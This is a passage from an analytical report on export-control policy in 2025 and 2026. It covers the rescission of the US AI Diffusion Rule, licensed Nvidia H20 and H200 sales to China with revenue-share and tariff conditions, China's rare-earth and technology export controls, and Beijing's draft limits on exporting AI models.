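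Only a new regulation could remove the Diffusion Rule, and that took another year and a half. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, concluded that it was, and that Commerce therefore had to submit its policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule to Congress. GAO also found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, though BIS continued not to enforce it.

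Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the chips were going somewhere else. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule merged this requirement into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could not be sure whether the older one had lapsed with it.

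BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, made clear that a company still needed a licence to sell such chips to, for example, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. The only requirements BIS was not enforcing were those the Diffusion Rule had added. BIS had taken more than a year to resolve this doubt about Chinese buyers, the main target of the chip controls. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised exporters to check who ultimately owned their customers, wherever those customers operated.

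BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same regulation that introduced new controls on rented computing. The rescission removed the entry for model weights and most of the licence exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster, two parts survived. Companies can still send chips to most countries for manufacturing and storage without a licence, and the foreign direct product rule for AI chips still applies worldwide.

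### Leverage or danger?

The rule capped chip exports to Portugal and Switzerland, so it can't have been aimed only at a rival. Its treatment of model weights fits the explanation that it was meant to limit danger fairly well. BIS would have kept weights from almost every company outside the partner group, including companies with no connection to China, and the conditions for storing them were real precautions against theft. Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, still in force when BIS issued the rule, also made American developers report to the government on models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

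Leverage explains the chip caps better. The United States used its hold on the supply of chips to win concessions from other countries and their companies, and some of these had little to do with accidents or terrorism. Guards and windowless rooms protect a data centre from any thief, but the checks on owners and staff singled out links to China and the other embargoed countries. Operators also had to give up Chinese AI chips, though using them does not make a model more dangerous. Washington mostly wanted help in keeping technology from China, so the leverage served American power relative to China's, as it had in the December 2024 rule on chipmaking tools.

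Neither security nor bargaining for concessions explains the requirement that American companies keep half of their computing power at home. A data centre in Canada is no more dangerous than one in Texas, and Canada had nothing to concede. The requirement looks more like an attempt to keep the industry and its lead in the United States.

The way the rule ended fits an explanation based on domestic politics. Between January and May 2025 the administration in Washington changed, and the new one cared more about selling American technology and had heard the industry's complaints. China was no less of a rival in May than in January, and no country in the middle group had given the assurances that would have raised its cap.

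## Selling China weaker chips: the H20 and H200, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export rules. Nine months later the administration was ready to license the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing speed. Chinese companies then bought far fewer H200s than Washington was willing to allow, mainly because Beijing obstructed the purchases.

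### From a ban to a share of the revenue

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia privately that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's bandwidth to memory or to other chips, so officials had started to restrict features that TPP doesn't measure. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and orders it had no other use for.

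In July officials told Nvidia that they would grant licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to trade talks in which Washington wanted Chinese magnets. He also argued that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough chips to keep them dependent on American technology. In August President Trump added the condition that Nvidia and AMD give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he first asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, bargained him down.

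On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security holes in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from ordering the chip. Large orders never arrived, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to a summary by the software company VectorShift. The same summary cites Huang's estimate that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year. Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gives total revenue for the quarter as $57 billion. A 15% share of the H20 sales would have brought the US government about $7.5 million.

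On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

### The rule of 15 January 2026

BIS put the decision into a regulation that left the licence requirement in place and changed how officials judge applications. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The manufacturers' specifications give these results:

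| Chip | Fastest relevant speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 at 8 bits | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is only 81 points below the TPP limit, so BIS very likely set the limit to include that chip. The H200's TPP is more than three times the level at which the 2023 rule had imposed a presumption of denial.

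The exporter must also show that its total sales of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half its sales to American customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in TPP, from the day the chip went on sale in the United States to the day of the application. If Nvidia had sold a hypothetical one million H200s at home, it could sell up to 500,000 to China and Macau. That is ten times the basic three-year cap that the Diffusion Rule had set for countries such as India and Portugal. A chip made only for China would have a cap of zero because it would have no American sales, which removes the incentive to design another H20 for sale under this rule.

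The applicant must certify that the exports will not delay any American order for advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Read literally, this is hard to promise, because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, and Nvidia said on the November 2025 call that its cloud customers were sold out and that its supply was short of both memory and factory capacity. Officials decide how literally to read the rule.

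An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment in that country before export, though it can test a sample instead of every chip. The test confirms the chip's speed, memory and links. This guards against sellers understating a chip's capabilities, but it can't show how the buyer will use the chips.

The checks on use depend on paperwork from the buyer. The applicant must describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening procedures, and list any intended remote users who are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company is based in one of them. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not use the chips, even remotely. A buyer that rents out computing power must also agree not to give model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS approves.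 That condition is at odds with the practice of several Chinese cloud companies, which publish their models for anyone to download. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, but it can't inspect a data centre in China without the Chinese government's cooperation.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If Nvidia ships the same H200 to the same customer directly from Taiwan, the presumption of denial still applies. It also applies to Chinese companies' data centres in countries such as Malaysia, so the rule treats a ByteDance data centre in Beijing more leniently than one in Johor, which American officials could visit more easily. The rule probably requires the chips to pass through the United States so that the government can collect a tariff on them.

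### What Chinese companies bought

Almost no H200s reached China in the first half of 2026. In January, Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the chips were not allowed in. The US government granted licences to a wider group of buyers, but deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

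Beijing relaxed its block in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, says Chinese officials approved imports one by one, as American officials did with exports. Each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them.

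Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast, Stan (2026) reported that month in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. But it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, Hopper, in the quarter to 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

Those sales made up only about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the quarter. But if they were all H200s at roughly $30,000 each, China received about 80,000 chips, which would be enough to match the processing speed of Huawei's whole data centre at Horinger.

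On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before over a personal scandal that included allegations of Chinese spying. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* connects the scandal to closer scrutiny of Nvidia's sales in China. *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (Ng, 2026) reports that Beijing called the spying claims "purely unsubstantiated".

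Huang was back as chief executive within days, if ChinaTechNews's *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026) is right. In early December 2026, Washington did not appear to have withdrawn its approval for H200 sales. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, presents the halt as Nvidia's own decision. Nvidia could therefore probably still sell the chips with a licence, but it had announced no plan to do so.

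### Would selling keep China dependent?

Supporters of the sales argue that a Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips will not try very hard to replace them. Most AI developers write code for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and a company that switches to Huawei has to rewrite and retest a lot of it. Huawei's software improves as more customers use it and report its faults, so each customer that stays with Nvidia slows that improvement. Revenue from the sales also pays for research in the United States. Huang has made this case for years and said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

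Opponents answer that China has capable engineers and plenty of electricity but too little computing power, so selling it good chips relieves its labs' main shortage. They also expect Beijing to support Huawei whatever Washington sells, since Chinese leaders wanted their own chip industry decades before the controls.

The disagreement is largely about whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 910C does about 76% as much work as an H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H200. Selling China 100,000 H200s would therefore eventually leave it with less computing power only if the sale led Huawei to make at least 132,000 fewer 910Cs. Even then, China would gain the H200s before it lost the Huawei chips, so the sale would still be a bad choice for anyone who thinks the next few years matter most.

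If the supporters are right, Chinese companies that gain legal access should choose Nvidia, and Huawei should struggle to find customers. In 2026 the companies did want Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that a Reuters review found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects designed around Nvidia's restricted processors, in places ranging from rich coastal cities to remote western provinces. After four years of controls, many Chinese buyers had still not settled on domestic chips, and much of their use of Huawei's chips was due to the scarcity of Nvidia's.

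This supports only half of the case for selling the chips. Chinese developers still depended on Nvidia, but they had stayed dependent through long periods when legal sales were close to zero. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained, possibly in data centres abroad, on Nvidia chips that the United States has never allowed China to buy. Smuggled and rented chips already sustain China's dependence, so selling the H200 is hardly necessary to maintain it, although that supply may dry up.

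Huawei already had more Chinese orders than it could fill, so an H200 delivered in 2026 almost certainly added to China's computing power. Supporters of the sales therefore have to argue from the effect in later years. Huawei and its suppliers plan factories around expected demand, so a steady flow of Nvidia chips might lead them to build fewer.

Beijing also seems to think that buying Nvidia's chips would keep China dependent on them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that the Chinese government would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Its restrictions on the chips are some of the best evidence that the risk of dependence is real, since a government that did not fear dependence would have little reason to turn away good chips during a shortage. But the restrictions also defeat a policy of selling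 chips to keep China dependent, because if Beijing admits only as many as its leading labs urgently need, China gets extra computing power while Huawei keeps most of its market.

The American reversals made Beijing's position easier to defend at home. Chinese companies that ordered H20s in early 2025 lost access in April, could buy again in the summer, and then faced pressure from Chinese officials not to. The H200 followed a similar course, and deliveries stopped about three months after they began. A company planning a data centre for five years of use would want a Chinese supplier as insurance even if it preferred Nvidia's chips. Some analysts quoted by Ng expect the latest shock to put Chinese AI companies under pressure at first and then speed up domestic chip development. Keeping China dependent probably requires many years of reliable supply, which no American administration can promise.

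Nvidia's results undercut the argument that it needed Chinese sales to fund its research. Its quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, though it sold almost nothing to China for most of that time. For the following quarter it forecast $130 billion, again with no Chinese data-centre sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The argument could become stronger if demand elsewhere fell, and it may apply better to American makers of chipmaking tools, which get a larger share of their sales from China.

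The opponents' predictions were more accurate in 2026, though one year can't settle a dispute about the 2030s. The opponents were right that computing power was scarce and that Beijing would protect Huawei. They have less of an explanation for why Beijing felt it had to keep Nvidia out if China's path to self-reliance is fixed.

### Charging for permission

There is a respectable argument for using a licence fee as a security control, which follows from Gowa's idea that exporters ignore the harm their sales do to national security. Economists usually recommend taxing an activity that harms others at a rate equal to the harm, so that only sales worth more than the damage go ahead. This is a response to the objection that a 25% payment does not make H200s any less useful to the Chinese army, and that Nvidia should not need a licence if the chips are harmless.

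Neither percentage seems to be based on an estimate of harm. Trump described the first as the result of haggling, and the rate rose by only two-thirds, from 15% to 25%, for a chip almost seven times as fast. The sums were also small. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million. If delaying Chinese AI by a year were worth $20 billion to the United States, the invented figure used earlier, $600 million would equal the value of 11 days' delay.

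The 15% share also had legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this ban strictly, striking down a harbour charge on exporters because it was based on the value of their cargo and not on their use of the port. A percentage of revenue has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act also prohibits fees for submitting or processing a licence application.

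The government could argue that the companies had agreed to pay, although a payment made to get a licence is not very voluntary. It could also argue that a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Shenzhen isn't exported from any American state. By late August 2025, Nvidia was telling investors that officials expected 15% or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

For the H200, the government used an import tariff instead. The chips enter the United States from Taiwan, incur a 25% duty under a law on imports and national security, pass their laboratory test and leave for China. The duty isn't in the January rule, but the rule requires the chips to leave from the United States, so they have to be imported first. A court might still decide that a duty on goods already destined for China is effectively an export tax. The question may never reach a court, though, because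 Nvidia is the company best placed to sue and it wanted the sales.

Charging companies to sell chips to China may cause Washington more trouble with its allies than in court. Once the United States earns money from those sales, ASML and Tokyo Electron can reasonably ask why their own governments should still limit what they sell there.

### A concession, a lobby or a lead

The relative-power explanation still accounts for the limits in the January rule, but not for why Washington changed course or asked for a share of the proceeds. BIS cites the need to maintain American technological superiority. It designed the conditions to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and continued to hold back the best chips. Keeping a rival a generation or so behind was American policy before 2022, and a government could return to it while still competing with China.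 But Jake Sullivan had rejected that approach as inadequate in 2022, and China had not become less of a rival since.

Leverage explains the timing of the H20 decision fairly well, since Lutnick openly said it was part of the same deal as the magnets. It explains the H200 decision less well. Trump made the offer after a summit with President Xi Jinping, which suggests a deal, but Beijing kept the chips out for more than half a year. A concession gains little in a negotiation if the other side mostly declines it. Perhaps Beijing wanted permission to buy the chips more than it wanted the chips themselves, or American officials misjudged what Beijing would make concessions to get.

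Domestic politics fits the H200 decision better. The decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, and it offered the president the revenue he wanted and Nvidia the customers it wanted. Sales stopped in the week after Huang resigned, when Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. *Jensen Huang's departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (The Star, 2026) reports that Congress was debating the annual defence bill and that the policy might soon tighten.

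BIS had issued its new rule on rented computing the day before Kress spoke, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Nvidia may have decided that a market making up 2% of its data-centre sales did not justify a fight with Washington. Chinese reluctance to accept deliveries gave it another reason to leave.

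## China's controls on rare earths and technology

The magnets that Howard Lutnick wanted from Beijing in the H20 deal were scarce because China had begun that April to require licences for exports of some of the metals in them. China had long been a target of export controls, from CoCom's stricter list to the American chip rules. In a study for the Dutch government, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues trace how it also came to use them. Its controls began in the late 1990s and at first mostly followed international practice on non-proliferation. The researchers conclude that Beijing built the present system mainly to deter and coerce other states in economic conflicts, and secondarily to help Chinese industry.

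### A law, a catalogue and two metals

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, a year and a half after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. It covers re-exports, transit and services to foreigners as well as exports. Article 48 goes beyond preventing the spread of weapons, since it lets China take reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm Chinese security or interests. In October 2024 China added regulations on dual-use items. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* explains that Article 49 of these regulations gave the commerce ministry a basis for controlling goods made abroad.

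China controls exports of know-how through a separate catalogue of technologies, which dates from 2001. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad and need a licence for restricted ones, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added algorithms that recommend content to individual users. Any buyer would have wanted TikTok's algorithm, so the change gave Beijing a veto over the sale. Chinese officials did not agree to let ByteDance license the algorithm for American use until 2025, during trade talks.

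Other entries protect industries in which China leads. In December 2023 China added some magnet-making methods to an existing ban on exporting technology for separating rare earths. In July 2025 it added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets the July additions as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies.

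China's first controls to worry foreign chipmakers covered gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductor components, optical systems and telecommunications equipment. China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium and 60% of its refined germanium. In July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its limits on ASML's machines, China announced that exporters would need licences for both metals. Exports fell to almost nothing in August and then resumed. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on stacked memory and foreign-made machines, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

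China's ban on antimony exports to the United States did not fully stop the trade. Antimony is used in flame retardants, batteries and some weapons. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so a good part of it was probably Chinese. BIS had already had the same problem with chips reaching China through third countries, and Beijing's later attempt to control goods outside China looks like a response to this kind of rerouting.

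### Why refining matters more than mining

The rare earths are 17 metals that occur in many countries, usually together in the same ore. The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China mined about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, did 91% of the refining and made 94% of sintered magnets, the strongest kind. Other countries that mine rare earths may therefore still have to send their ore to China for refining.

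Refining is difficult because neighbouring rare earths behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Plants dissolve the ore in acid and mix the solution with an organic liquid that takes up one metal slightly more readily than the next. Suppose a mixture holds equal amounts of two metals and each stage multiplies the ratio between them by 1.5. Making one metal 99.9% pure requires raising the ratio from 1 to 999, which takes about 17 stages (1.5ⁿ = 999, so n ≈ 17). That is an ideal minimum for one metal. A real plant also has to recover the other metal and repeat the work for other pairs, so it may need hundreds of tanks, which can take months to balance.

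The process also produces acidic and sometimes radioactive waste. Mountain Pass, a Californian mine that once supplied most of the world's rare earths, stopped refining in the late 1990s after waste-water leaks and cheap Chinese competition. Chinese refiners had lower costs, looser environmental rules, decades of state-funded research and access to southern clays unusually rich in the heavier rare earths. Magnet makers then moved close to the refiners and to their own customers in the electronics industry.

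Most strong magnets consist mainly of iron, neodymium and boron. They weaken when they get hot, so manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium to those for electric cars. Lithography machines use strong magnets in the motors that position the silicon wafer, and etching machines often have chambers coated with yttrium oxide to protect them from the plasma inside. Missiles steer with small motors whose magnets may contain samarium, since samarium magnets withstand more heat than neodymium ones, and jet engines need yttrium to coat their turbine blades.

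### From tariffs to a truce in 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The list included dysprosium, terbium, samarium and yttrium but not neodymium. The choice was clever because mines and refineries outside China produced some neodymium but hardly any of the heavier metals.

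China required licences for exports to every country, and officials processed applications slowly. In May China exported about 1,240 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, 74% less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week, Suzuki halted production of its Swift in Japan, and several European parts makers shut down production lines. Most of the parts these companies lacked cost very little compared with the car.

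The United States and China had agreed to cut their tariffs that month. But the United States accused China of withholding the licences it had promised, and retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. After talks in London in June, China issued more licences and the United States lifted those restrictions. The H20 decision followed in July.

The truce nearly collapsed over the Affiliates Rule, BIS's September 2025 extension of the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Until then, a listed company could keep buying American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule added up the stakes of listed owners, so it covered a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another. It also covered thousands of companies that no American official had examined individually. An exporter that did not know who owned its customer had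 to find out or apply for a licence.

Ten days later, on 9 October, China announced its broadest controls yet. They covered five more rare earths, some battery materials and industrial diamonds. Foreign companies would also need a Chinese licence to ship certain foreign-made products, such as magnets, between countries outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value. The US threshold for controlled parts is usually 25%. China also claimed control over products made abroad with its rare-earth technology, much as the US foreign direct product rule does for chips.

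Beijing planned to refuse most applications from foreign militaries and to decide case by case on rare earths for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. This could have given Chinese officials a say in what TSMC and its suppliers made. Geopolitechs cites a person familiar with ASML who said the company was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives.

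Another October measure protected China's hold on rare-earth supply. In *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), the Ministry of Commerce required licences to export technology for mining, refining and recycling rare earths and for making magnets. The requirement also covered help with assembling, repairing or upgrading a production line, and it applied to Chinese citizens as well as companies. Exporters also needed a licence for uncontrolled goods if they knew the goods would substantially help rare-earth production abroad. BIS had used a similar method in 2022, when it stopped American engineers from servicing advanced Chinese chip factories.

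Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but both sides backed down after he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods. China agreed to buy American soybeans and, before the 0.1% test took effect, suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026. It also suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026.

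China still required the April licences for exports of seven rare earths in late 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The suspensions had mostly removed a threat of worse controls and left in place the controls that had closed the car factories.

### When the year ran out

Both governments extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027 instead of letting them lapse in November 2026. The United States had extended its pause on the Affiliates Rule by 7 November, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026), and China extended the pause on its October controls on 9 November. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, describes China's extension as part of a wider suspension of Chinese tariffs and countermeasures while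 the two sides negotiated a lasting trade deal.

BIS then issued its rule on rented computing power. On 17 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and were friendly in public, but they did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

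On 24 November, three days before its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban was due to end, China could easily have carried out the threat. Instead it extended the pause to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher told Global Times that this showed goodwill. The two-month extension also kept the threat available for the next round of talks and, unlike a permanent repeal, gave the other side a reason to cooperate. Beijing may simply have cared less about rented Nvidia chips than its spokespeople suggested, given how many H200s it had turned away.

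China kept adding narrower controls during the truce. In June 2026 it barred dual-use exports to ten more American organisations. In August it tightened controls on exports of drones, drone parts and related technology to the United States, according to the law firm CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*. The truce therefore restrained controls that could stop whole industries, but not those aimed at particular companies or products.

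### Replacing magnets and replacing chips

In September 2010, Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain after a collision near islands that both countries claim. It released him within three weeks, but Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan reportedly stopped for about two months, an early warning about Japan's dependence on China. China denied imposing an embargo, and the trade data don't show a clear halt in shipments. China had also already cut its worldwide export quotas by about 40% in July, so the dispute can't explain the whole shortage.

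Prices of some rare earths rose about tenfold by the middle of 2011. Manufacturers then redesigned products to use less, smugglers evaded China's export quotas, and prices collapsed. In 2014 the World Trade Organization ruled against the quotas, and China dropped them the next year. Japan had meanwhile put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company whose refinery in Malaysia began production in late 2012. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports eventually fell from about 90% to around 60%, but Japan still relied on China for almost all its dysprosium and terbium.

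The collapse in prices also hurt competitors. The American company Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015 after spending heavily on reopening Mountain Pass. Lynas survived partly because its Japanese lenders eased their terms. A new refinery will struggle to stay in business after the crisis that justified it when the dominant producer can sell at a lower price. In July 2025 the Pentagon tried to solve this problem for Mountain Pass's new owner, MP Materials, by guaranteeing it a minimum price for ten years at nearly twice the market price at the time. Kooi's model supports this kind of payment.

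Recent projects give a rough idea of how long replacement takes:

| Stage | Example outside China | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Refining, at an existing mine | Mountain Pass, under new owners from 2017 | About six years to produce separated rare earths again |
| Heavy rare earths, at an existing refinery | Lynas in Malaysia, announced in 2024 | About a year to its first dysprosium |
| Magnets | Neo Performance Materials in Estonia, begun in 2023 | About two years to open the factory |

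A new mine can take more than a decade to open, but the harder problem for refiners and magnet makers is scale. China exported about 58,000 tonnes of magnets in 2024, and the Estonian factory's first stage can make 2,000 tonnes a year, so replacing those exports would take about 29 factories of that size. All would need refined metal, and many would need equipment or engineers that China now restricts. Other countries could probably cover their most urgent needs within two to four years, but replacing most Chinese supply may take until the mid-2030s.

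Leading-edge chips take longer to replace than rare earth magnets, because Chinese firms still have no substitute for ASML's EUV machines, while engineers in Japan and Germany still know how to make the magnets.

But magnets make a better threat. A car factory that runs out of them stops within weeks, and its workers and owners complain to their government at once. An AI lab that can't buy better chips keeps working with the ones it has and falls behind gradually. China also loses little by withholding magnets, since magnet exports bring in only a few billion dollars a year, much less than the $50 billion a year that Huang said the Chinese chip market was worth. China's rare earth controls are therefore better suited to winning a concession within months, while American chip controls are better suited to delaying a rival for years.

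The threat weakens with use, however. Most carmakers had no reason to pay extra for a magnet from Estonia until the shortages of 2025. Armed forces use only a small share of the world's magnets and worry less about the price, so they can become independent of Chinese supply sooner than carmakers can.

### Leverage or non-proliferation?

China justifies its controls in much the same terms as the United States. China Daily's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry cited national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation when it listed the ten American organisations in June 2026. Some of the controls fit these reasons. The ban on dual-use exports to American military users stayed in force throughout the truce, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).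 Qiao-Franco and colleagues also connect some of China's earlier controls on drone technology to the war in Ukraine, where both armies were using Chinese parts.

The larger controls are much harder to explain as security measures, and their timing and targets are what we would expect if China were using them as leverage. China relaxed its controls on holmium and gallium in November 2025 after a tariff cut and a soybean order, neither of which made foreign access to these metals less of a threat to peace than it had been in October. The gallium ban and the drone controls of August 2026 each targeted a single country, though a dangerous technology would be dangerous elsewhere too. China also timed several of its measures to follow foreign restrictions by only a few days.

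The worldwide licensing requirement of April 2025 was less clearly retaliation, since it hurt Japanese and European companies whose governments had not started the tariff dispute. Beijing may have wanted to stop those companies from passing magnets on to American buyers, as traders had apparently done with antimony. The requirement also gave Beijing leverage in its disputes with other countries. In January 2026, after Japan's prime minister made remarks about defending Taiwan, China banned dual-use exports to Japan's armed forces and to anyone else who would use them to strengthen Japan's military.

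Leverage explains only some of China's controls. China restricts the technology for making magnets but sells the magnets themselves in normal times, as the economic-rivalry explanation predicts for a country protecting its market share. The permanent ban on sales to American military users makes most sense as an attempt to hold back a rival's armed forces. But the case for leverage is strong for the measures that Beijing was willing to suspend, which were also the ones that did the most damage.

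The threat evidently worked on Washington too. American officials had long said that export controls were a security matter and not open to bargaining, yet they suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that analysts thought Trump had gained little from three meetings with Xi that year. The November chip rule still went ahead, so China's hold on rare earths seems to have been strong enough to stop or delay some American controls but not to remove the main ones.

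### Could Beijing restrict open-weight models?

China may next extend its controls to AI models. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that the talks reportedly covered whether foreigners should be able to download the models' weights.

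On 16 October the government published a draft revision of the technology catalogue with 23 entries on AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It covers running a model abroad if the model contains restricted technology, but not serving foreign customers over the internet, according to the Reuters report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). The public comment period closed on 15 November, and exporters already had to register some transfers while awaiting the final rules.

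The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The exemption protects models that anyone can already download, but it may not cover new ones. A model's weights are not public until its developer posts them, so officials could treat the first release as an export that needs a licence. The burden on developers would then depend largely on how simple the licensing process was.

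The commerce ministry's reasons are more convincing for AI than for rare earths. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) cites the risk that people will use AI to write malicious code and attack infrastructure, and the ministry denies targeting any country. Keeping models on Chinese servers would let companies refuse suspicious customers, but it would serve a government seeking leverage just as well.

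China would lose advantages by restricting the release of model weights. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how free models attract users whose work leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, developers had published over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open weights partly as a hedge against American limits on computing power. Foreigners who download a Chinese model run it on their own chips, whereas a Chinese company that served them all from its own data centres would need many more of the chips it can't get. Companies have warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

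Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Chinese officials routinely insist on both. The October draft suggests that most models will stay open while the state holds back a few, probably those trained on sensitive data or especially good at hacking. A general ban on open models seems unlikely while Chinese companies are short of chips and still winning foreign users.

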